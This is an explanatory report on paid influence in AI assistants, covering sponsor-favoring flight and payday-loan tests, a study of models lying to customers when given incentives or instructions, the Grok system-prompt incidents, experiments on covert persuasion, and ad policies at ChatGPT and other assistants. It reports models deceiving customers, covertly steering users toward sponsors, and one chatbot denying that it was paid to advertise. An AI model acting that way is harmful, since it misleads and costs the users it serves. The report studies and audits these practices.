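- A second model, acting as judge, had a limit of 64 tokens. It used them all on reasoning and returned a blank, so the program recorded every reply as unclear. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when it should have been around 65% with that judge.
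- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The program saved a blank reply and missed any sponsored flight that the answer had mentioned.
- The judge read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt, so the judge decided that the assistant had told the user about the sponsorship. Concealment appeared to be 3%, while the corrected average for the open models was 72%.

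All three errors made the models look better than they were. An operator that wants good news about its assistant might have stopped there.

The measured rate of sponsored recommendations also depends on which model judges the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, it was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. The judges agreed less about whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. A company that compares this year's score with last year's therefore needs to use the same judge for both.

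For payday loans, Maier and colleagues replaced the judge with a keyword search that counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8%. But the search would also count a reply that warned the user against payday loans. The researchers read 30 replies at random and estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted in this way. Even if they found no miscounts among the 30, the true miscount rate could be as high as about 10%, and higher still for an individual model. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the models recommended the loans.

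### Whether a comparison table protects the user

Maier and colleagues also tested what a user could do. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the sponsorship cue in place:

| What the user adds | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
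| Ignore instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the request for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, this price rule alone worked nearly as well as the combined request. The table may have helped on GPT-4o, where the rate was 13% with the price rule alone and zero with the combined request. The study did not test a table without the price rule, so the table's separate effect is unknown.

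Asking the assistant to be independent worked worst, and on some models hardly worked. A specific rule leaves the model less room to favor the sponsor, and one was easy to write here because the flights differed mainly in price. It is harder to write one for the joiner's choice of accounting software. She could ask for a table showing the yearly cost for four employees, payroll support and the fee for exporting her records, and choose for herself.

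Even a good table covers only the options the model is given. In these tests, the list always included the cheaper flight, but an operator could remove a rival's product before the model reads the list, and the table would still look complete. The joiner can check for this by naming a product she already knows about and asking why it isn't in the table.

Maier and colleagues point out that the user's request for a table worked better than an instruction from the operator. GPT-4o's rate of favouring the sponsor fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt told it to act only in the customer's interests, and was zero with the table request. However, the operator's instruction stated a general aim, while the user's request determined the answer. An operator could use the same specific rule or delete the cue.

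### Whether the model is only following instructions

One could object that these tests measure obedience. The system prompt outranks the user's message, and a booking site may legitimately promote its partners, so a model that does what the site asks is working as designed. On this view, whoever wrote the cue is at fault.

Wu and colleagues reply that the cue was a suggestion and left the decision to the model. One version asked the assistant to prioritize displaying the sponsors' flights, another asked it to try to guide customers toward them, and a third said company guidelines recommended favoring them. The wording made no significant difference, but rates varied widely between models given the same instructions, so the model's own behavior must account for part of the result.

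The reply is less convincing for the trials without reasoning, where the prompt asked for a flight suggestion and told the model to add nothing else. The model could not show the sponsored flight first, explain the price difference and recommend the cheaper one, as a human agent might do to satisfy both the sponsor and the user.

The payday-loan results are harder to explain as obedience, because that cue allowed promotion only for the user's benefit. A model that recommended a harmful loan was not following it closely. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when the system prompt also told them to act only in the customer's interests.

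A later test separates what a model does on its own from what it does when instructed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in customer-service roles where a customer was owed something, such as a refund. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, so a later denial could not be an honest mistake. In one condition, the model had only a private business reason to deny the claim. In the other, it was explicitly told to deny it and give a false explanation.

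| Model | Lies with a business incentive only | Lies when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% to 38% |
| Grok 4.3 | 22% to 26% | 83% to 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% to 39% | 84% to 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% to 54% | 86% to 87% |

The ranges cover simulated customers with three levels of initial trust. Claude Sonnet 5 lied mostly when told to, which fits the objection. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied without being told to, and GPT-5.5 didn't lie even when told to. The customer's initial trust had little effect on how often the models lied, but trusting customers caught far fewer of the lies.

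These models are newer than the ones in the flight study, and the best results are encouraging. But a model that refuses to lie about a refund may still favor a sponsor, because it can steer the user without lying. The models in the flight study recommended the expensive flight without stating any false facts about either flight. Not all newer models have improved on the flight test. Two of the open models in the replication, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B, came out in February and April 2026 and had the highest rates of sponsored recommendations, at 81% and 73%.

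The objection matters little to the user, who gets the more expensive flight whether the model obeyed a cue or went beyond it. To fix the problem, the operator should remove or rewrite the cue if the model was obeying it, but may need a different model if it went beyond the cue.

### Hidden instructions without a sponsor

Promoting an opinion through a system prompt is as easy as promoting an airline. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorization to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

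People noticed within hours because the replies had nothing to do with the questions. An instruction that affects only relevant answers is much harder to spot. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An answer written under that instruction could have looked well sourced and balanced. The instruction fits the second tier of influence, except that the interest involved is political rather than commercial.

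Publishing the system prompt helps, but users have to trust that the published version is the one in use. Publication also doesn't reveal influence from outside the prompt. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) identifies groups of neurons in a model that affect how readily it recommends particular brands, and proposes using them for advertising. An operator that did this could publish a system prompt that doesn't mention the sponsor at all.

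*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that disclosure should depend on the effect of payment, not the method of influence. If payment materially changes what an assistant tends to recommend, users should be able to distinguish that influence from the rest of the answer. Applying this rule requires measuring the effect by testing the assistant with and without the intervention.

### Running the test on a real assistant

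An operator can run the full comparison because it controls the system prompt. The flight studies and their errors suggest the following design:

1. Write two system prompts that differ only in the cue. Add a third that names the same company for a neutral reason, because seeing the name may be enough to make the model recommend it.
2. Rotate the role of sponsor among similar companies, so that the model's existing opinion of a brand doesn't distort the result.
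3. Include cases in which the sponsored product is better, equal and worse. An assistant that avoids a sponsor's product even when it is the best choice also fails the user.
4. Vary the user's wealth but keep the reason for the purchase the same.
5. Record whether each reply mentions the sponsorship and the price, as well as which product it recommends.
6. Score the replies with two different judges, then read a sample by hand. Include blank replies, replies marked as unclear, and any that a keyword search counted.
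7. Report the results separately for each reasoning setting, and repeat the test when the model or system prompt changes.

An outside tester usually can't remove the cue. But if the provider sells access to the same model, the tester can send it the same question and product list without the operator's system prompt and compare the answers. A difference would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove sponsorship, because it could come from anything the operator added, including search tools and safety instructions.

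She can also give the assistant two product descriptions, record its choice over many new conversations, then swap only the brand names and repeat the test. If the assistant still recommends the same brand, it favors that brand. The cause could be a sponsor's cue, the model's training or the brand's reputation, and only the operator or provider can say which.

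## Measuring whether users notice the influence and act on it

An assistant that recommends a sponsor's flight half the time won't necessarily sell it half the time. The user may ignore the advice, recognize that it favors the sponsor, or take it and be happy with the result. Only experiments on people can distinguish these outcomes, and since 2024 researchers have run several on shopping, investing and politics.

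### What to measure

Suppose the joiner buys the accounting package that a sponsor paid her assistant to promote. To judge whether the sponsor exploited her trust, we would need to know whether she would have bought it anyway, whether she noticed the promotion, and whether she still wants the package after learning that the sponsor paid for the promotion.

Researchers randomly assign some people to an assistant that promotes a product and others to one that doesn't, then compare how often each group chooses the product. They compare groups because nobody can observe what the same person would have chosen with the other assistant. The sponsorship tests make the same comparison using the model's recommendations instead of people's choices.

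Researchers measure whether users noticed a promotion by asking them afterwards whether the assistant favored any product, and which one. They also need to ask people who saw no promotion, because some of them will suspect favoritism anyway.

Researchers test whether people stand by a choice by telling them about the promotion and letting them change their minds, preferably with money at stake. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who bought a product for good reasons should still find those reasons good after learning who paid for the promotion. The test is imperfect because people also stick with choices out of inertia.

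### An experiment with 2,012 e-book readers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, took all three measurements. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books it showed, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average, and people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

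Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | At the top of each results page, unlabeled | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chat with placement | First in the row of suggestions, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
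| Chat with persuasion | The model had instructions to nudge people toward them | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion and disclosure | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The chat format apparently had little effect by itself. Chat with placement led to 4.4 percentage points more sponsored choices than search with placement, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing the model to persuade, in its system prompt, added another 34.4 points. The researchers divided participants among five models from different companies and found no significant differences between the models.

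Position also mattered less to these readers than to the shopping agents in the mock shop, perhaps because the chat showed only five books per search and people could easily look at them all.

### How the models sold the books

Salvi and colleagues checked the chatbots' descriptions for eleven techniques. Superlatives and emotional language appeared in nearly all descriptions of sponsored books but few of the others. The chatbots also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often. Outright false claims were rare and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to.

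The models did much of their selling by neglecting the other books. They gave unsponsored books caveats or warnings 55 percentage points more often than sponsored ones, and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model talked down the alternatives. This correlation may not be causal, because the models chose their own techniques and may have tried harder with readers who were easier to persuade. Operators and auditors can still look for the same pattern in conversation logs by comparing the length and caveats of each product's description.

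When the model had to conceal its persuasion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. The model mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, and it used fewer caveats and personal appeals. In the researchers' statistical model, changes in technique account for about 57% of the fall. A company that hides its influence therefore loses some sales, but the share choosing a sponsored book was still 14 points higher with concealed persuasion than with neutral chat.

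### What the detection scores mean

Participants first said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favored, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The average score is therefore the share of people who reported bias multiplied by the share of the books they named that were sponsored. With open persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 17.9%. Few people noticed the bias, but those who did could usually identify the promoted books. In the search version, people who reported bias named the right books only 24% of the time, close to what guessing would produce.

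The 35.1% for the version with disclosure doesn't measure how many people saw the labels. Someone could read a label, decide that the chatbot was being open about its sponsors, honestly report no bias, and score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people saw which books were sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments. Asking separately which books had a label would have shown how many people noticed the labels.

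A much larger share of people, 61%, noticed the steering in an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people toward one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. Favoritism is probably easier to spot between two products than across a catalog. About 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other one. The effect was weaker but still statistically significant among those who noticed the steering.

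### Whether people stood by their books

After choosing a book, participants in the e-book experiments could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. All participants then learned which books were sponsored and decided again. The last column of the table shows the resulting changes.

Salvi and colleagues see signs of real conviction here, because people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books as much as other participants did. That evidence is thin, because about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40, so most people didn't care much about their choice in any version of the study.

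The drop after the explanation is also larger than it looks, because only people who had kept their book could give it up. Five points out of roughly 35% is about one in seven of them. That average includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to regret. The experiment also didn't measure whether people would choose the same book again. Sending them back to the catalog would have been a better test, because someone who resented the steering but slightly preferred the book to a dollar would have kept it.

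After getting the full explanation, people who had read the warning and seen the labels changed their minds as often as people who had seen neither. They evidently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

Telling people the truth can have more effect when the assistant has changed a belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it among people who had been unsure, and later corrections reversed the effect. People learn from a correction what is wrong with a claim, whereas the readers learned only that somebody had promoted their book, which might still be good.

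### Labels that people miss or discount

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a cut of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The versions with and without labels were also tested in separate experiments, one in January 2026 and one in February, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

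Anyone planning a similar test can estimate the number of people needed in each group with a standard rule of thumb:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the typical share of people who choose the sponsored product and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With *p* at 0.58, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 people per group, close to the 400 in these experiments, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,560.

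Many people don't notice ad labels in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot that had no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. The labeled version put a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer containing an ad. Of the people who used it, 49% didn't notice the label, and only three or four clicked it (the paper gives both numbers). Between 67% and 88% of people in the ad groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but many didn't think of them as advertising. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a diet plan that recommends a particular calorie-tracking app as if it were an ordinary tip.

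Some participants questioned the chatbot instead of clicking the label. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Others found promotions in text they were going to use under their own names. In one participant's cover letter, the chatbot included a sentence about making classroom materials in Canva, a design program it was advertising. A sponsor that can influence a writing assistant can thus get users to repeat its message to other people.

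This study provides better evidence about whether participants noticed the ads than about whether the ads influenced them. Participants did not have to choose a product, so the evidence of influence comes mostly from their own descriptions. Each combination of version and model had only about 30 people. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, which probably made the ads easier to spot than occasional ones would be.

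A disclosure can also be too vague to use. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing *x* units each period, the final values are proportional to

0.91(*x* − 2) and 0.97(*x* − 6)

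so the cheaper fund depends only on whether *x* is above or below about 67, however the index performs. Unlike the e-book experiments, this one had a right answer for every participant.

| Advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
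| Another participant paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference in either direction. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice but not which fund would earn it, so they could not tell which advice to discount. They could only distrust the chatbot in general, which would have hurt those it advised well. A label on a specific product gives people more specific information, though even that had little clear effect on the e-book readers.

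### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

User ratings can't replace these experiments, because hidden influence can raise them. In the Michigan study by Tang and colleagues, people rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Labeling the ads lowered the ratings.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on pairs of answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. People tended to prefer positions where the ad was less visible, and when the ad was labeled, their preference shifted toward placing it at the end of the answer. A company that tunes its product to ratings like these will get higher ratings by making ads harder to notice.

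### Spending more without buying better

In *The price of advice*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal (2025) measured how chatbots affect spending. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

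All the chatbot groups spent more than the search group, and the group with the steering chatbot spent the most, over €1 more on average. The products had no better Amazon ratings than those the search group bought, though ratings are a rough measure of quality, especially for something like a black T-shirt. People who used chatbots also reported lower trust and found the task harder, so spending more didn't depend on trusting the assistant more.

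Since the ordinary chatbots raised spending too, the sales instruction can't have caused the whole euro of extra spending. Zac and Gal found that chatbots drew attention to established brands, whereas Amazon's search tends to favor best sellers. To isolate the effect of the instruction, a tester should compare the steering chatbot with the ordinary one rather than with search.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It analyzed browsing records that people had agreed to share and found that assistants can move users toward brands they had not previously engaged with. The researchers didn't assign anyone to an assistant, so other causes are harder to exclude.

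### Eight weeks of covert political argument

Chatbots can be very persuasive about politics when people argue with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots were more persuasive than world-championship debaters. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of this persuasive power in real life.

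For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and had voters use it for four weeks so they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

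Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The chatbot had few chances to argue covertly because basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Forty percent of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did come up, the covert argument had a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument. Even among people the covert argument reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

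Timing may also exaggerate the gap. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, when some covert mentions were already weeks old. Among the quarter of respondents who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. That group isn't a random sample, so the figure is only suggestive.

On five-point scales, the covert group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But noticing the influence again did not mean resisting it. People recognized the open conversation as persuasion far more clearly, yet it influenced them about ten times as much as the covert one.

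### Why a product choice moves more easily than an opinion

In the e-book experiments, concealed persuasion raised sponsored choices by 14 points over neutral chat. In a separate study, covert argument barely moved opinions on basic income. The studies used different measures, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but there are several reasons to expect a gap.

Every conversation in the book shop was about choosing a book, so the chatbot could promote one each time. The political chatbot had to wait for users to raise a relevant topic, and raising one itself would have made its influence more noticeable.

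Shoppers also often start without a preference. Few readers have a view on which of five unfamiliar novels is best, and a small push can settle a choice between books that seem about equally good. The political chatbot argued against a position the user already held, although the researchers chose basic income partly because many Americans don't have firm views on it.

An assistant also has more control over what users buy than over what they believe. When a user shops, the assistant chooses which products to show, describes them, and can make the competing ones look dull. A voter has already heard about the economy from many other sources, and a passing remark about basic income doesn't erase that information.

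The first of these reasons may matter most. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favorable or a balanced view of it. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Opinions can evidently shift when the conversation is about the subject of the opinion. A voter who asks an assistant how to vote on a ballot measure is more like the book buyer than like someone who hears about basic income while planning a budget.

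### Low stakes and instructed persuaders

People had little to lose in most of these experiments. Under the fund experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average. The e-book readers were choosing a gift, and the clothing buyers had €15 to spend. With more at stake, people might check more carefully, or they might rely more on advice because the decision is harder.

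Knowing what to do gave people only limited protection in the fund experiment. Among those who invested at least 67 of their 100 units each period, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of them may have been following a familiar rule, to pick the lower management fee, without working out the total cost. A confident argument could easily persuade someone to abandon such a rule.

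Most of the large effects also come from models instructed to persuade, so they show what an operator could achieve with a few lines in a system prompt rather than how assistants normally affect their users. Two studies of charitable giving illustrate the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems set up as persuaders were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person about how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

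Each shopping and investing experiment also covered one kind of purchase, usually in a single session. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could build either trust or suspicion. They chose the sponsored books at random, so their results may understate the influence of a real advertiser, who could promote products that suit each reader.

AI models are a poor substitute for human participants, even though testing every product and label on people is expensive. Ai and colleagues had eight leading models predict which advertisement placements people would prefer. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their answers when the two options were swapped, and their choices differed systematically from the human judges'.

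## Placing, labelling and detecting advertisements in assistants

In the e-book shop, the chatbot did the selling. Companies that run ads in real assistants say they instead show a labeled ad near the answer and don't let advertisers influence the answer itself. Anyone can see whether an ad is labeled, but checking whether advertisers influenced the answer takes an experiment, and even a good experiment can miss influence that only the company could find.

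### Four ways to place an ad

An operator can decide to carry no ads. Nobody then pays for the joiner's assistant to mention an accounting package, and the rule is easy to enforce because any sponsored item breaks it. But the operator gives up income that could help cover the cost of users who don't pay. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 5% for the share of OpenAI's users who pay for a subscription. An ad-free assistant can still pass on affiliate links from tools, and claims from articles that vendors wrote to sway its answers.

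The company can also put ads in a separate block above or below the answer. It can generate the answer first and choose the ads afterwards, so the model never has to read the advertiser's text. The joiner can skip the block, and an auditor can count the ads in it.

A labeled item among the answer's sources or products can be more useful to the user. If she asks for a moisture meter under £60, a paid listing may be what she wants, and she can compare its price with the others. But a place near the top of the list is valuable in itself, and the label must stay with that item when the model rewrites the list.

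The last option is to write the promotion into the prose, where the model can fit the sponsor's product to the needs the joiner has described. Heineking and colleagues review several auctions that researchers have proposed for this. In one, advertisers bid for a paragraph, and the winning ad goes into the context of the model that writes the paragraph. In another, they bid for prominence, which could mean more words or a better position. Dütting and colleagues go further and propose selling influence over every word.

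Suppose two accounting vendors each run a model that proposes probabilities for the next word, and the auction averages the proposals in proportion to the bids. At some point in the answer, vendor A's model gives A's name a probability of 0.9 and vendor B's model gives it 0.1. If A bids three times as much as B, the probability becomes

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The same averaging happens for all the other words, so the ad has no beginning or end where a label could be attached. Soumalias and colleagues propose a limit on how far the text may differ from what an ordinary model would write. This gives the user some protection but doesn't solve the labelling problem.

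### What the main assistants do

As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no working product with a publicly documented auction for text inside answers. They compared what the companies' own documents said at the time:

| Assistant | Where paid items appear | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the Free and Go plans | Ads have labels and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation can trigger an ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
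| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, inside the overview | Ads come from existing search and shopping campaigns |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats | Conversations may personalize ads across Meta's apps |
| Perplexity | None in its product listings | An algorithm ranks products, and advertisers cannot pay to appear |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links beside chats, no advertiser influence on responses, and no unsolicited product placements |

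Copilot's "ad voice" shows users the reason for an ad, but they could mistake it for the assistant's own recommendation. Labels matter most for Google's ads inside AI Overviews, because a reader may not see where the overview ends and the ad begins. Maier and colleagues note that Google brought ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026), but by spring it wasn't ruling them out, according to Search Engine Land.

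Anthropic's promise is the broadest in the table because it covers both the wording of answers and the space around them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes how the company also used the promise to compete with OpenAI in a Super Bowl campaign. A company that wins customers with a promise like this loses more by breaking it, but it can still change its policy. Perplexity started testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and later dropped them.

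### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. An advertiser writes a headline and a description, sets a maximum bid, and can add "context hints" about the conversations where its product might be relevant. The system compares these with the user's conversation. The guide suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

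The guide doesn't give a formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one accounting vendor bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, which gives 2.0, and another bids $4 with a relevance of 0.8, which gives 3.2. The second vendor wins despite its lower bid, and pays only the $2.50 per click (2.0 / 0.8) needed to match its rival's 2.0.

Advertisers' bids now seem to matter more in ranking ChatGPT's ads than OpenAI first suggested. In February 2026, OpenAI told users in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that the ad most relevant to the chat would come first. Its current user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the ranking combines relevance with bids.

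When personalization is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the joiner's earlier responses to ads. If she turns it off, she still gets ads based on the current chat. OpenAI says advertisers never see her conversations and receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

The FAQ says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. The model can't see an ad unless the joiner selects "Ask ChatGPT" on it. The assistant then reads the ad to answer her questions, and later chats can refer back to that conversation if she has chat history switched on. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence these answers either. But the ad's text is now in the model's context, so a tester should treat it like any other outside content and check whether the model follows instructions in it.

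The separation may also get harder to maintain as ad formats change. 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers in September. A user who talks to a sponsor's agent no longer gets an independent answer with an ad beside it.

### Topics that are off limits

OpenAI says ads may not appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, or in accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It first said "regulated topics" were off limits too. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, the company began to allow some health and finance advertisers in August, by which time its ad rules had changed four times since March. Even approved advertisers still can't show ads in conversations about personal health.

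To apply these rules, software has to judge each conversation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions how it could do this reliably across billions of highly personal questions. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, provides some evidence in its study *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the study covered 50,000 prompts in 20 categories.

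ChatGPT showed ads on 26% of the commercial prompts, close to the 29% in Google's AI Mode, its conversational search. On healthcare prompts, ChatGPT showed ads 29% of the time and AI Mode 3%. Ads also appeared on News & Politics prompts, where more than half of them were unrelated to the prompt. The figures show that OpenAI's health restriction is much narrower than "no ads near health" would suggest. They don't prove that OpenAI broke its rules, since a shopping question about healthcare need not concern the user's own health. An auditor should test the restriction with pairs of prompts about the same product, only one of which mentions a personal symptom.

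### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI announced its plan for ads on January 16, 2026 and started the US test on February 9, for logged-in adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. In March it said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, reporting "no impact on consumer trust metrics" without giving figures. In May it introduced self-service buying and payment per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

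By August 11 the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Later that month they reached 31 European countries, six months after the first test, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

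On October 21, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers for ChatGPT ads. The advertiser total includes everyone who has run a campaign since the launch, so fewer may be active at any one time. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89. It also reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

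In early October OpenAI also announced that it would begin testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, starting in the United States later that month. *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that software first assesses whether the conversation is emotionally vulnerable or sensitive.

### An audit of who sees the ads

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. They and Ro Encarnación had published an audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, a method called a sock-puppet audit. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s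 first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

That is about 2.8 ads per 100 conversations, far below SE Ranking's 26%. SE Ranking used commercial prompts, which probably explains much of the gap, and OpenAI was expanding its ad business throughout the year. An ad rate for ChatGPT is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used and when.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. The effect looks tiny, but it compounds. For two accounts $50,000 apart, the odds differ by a factor of

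0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the poorer account sees ads in 2.8% of conversations, the richer one would see them in about 1.0%. Rounding alone makes this estimate uncertain, since a true value of 0.975 would give a factor of 0.28, and 0.985 would give 0.47.

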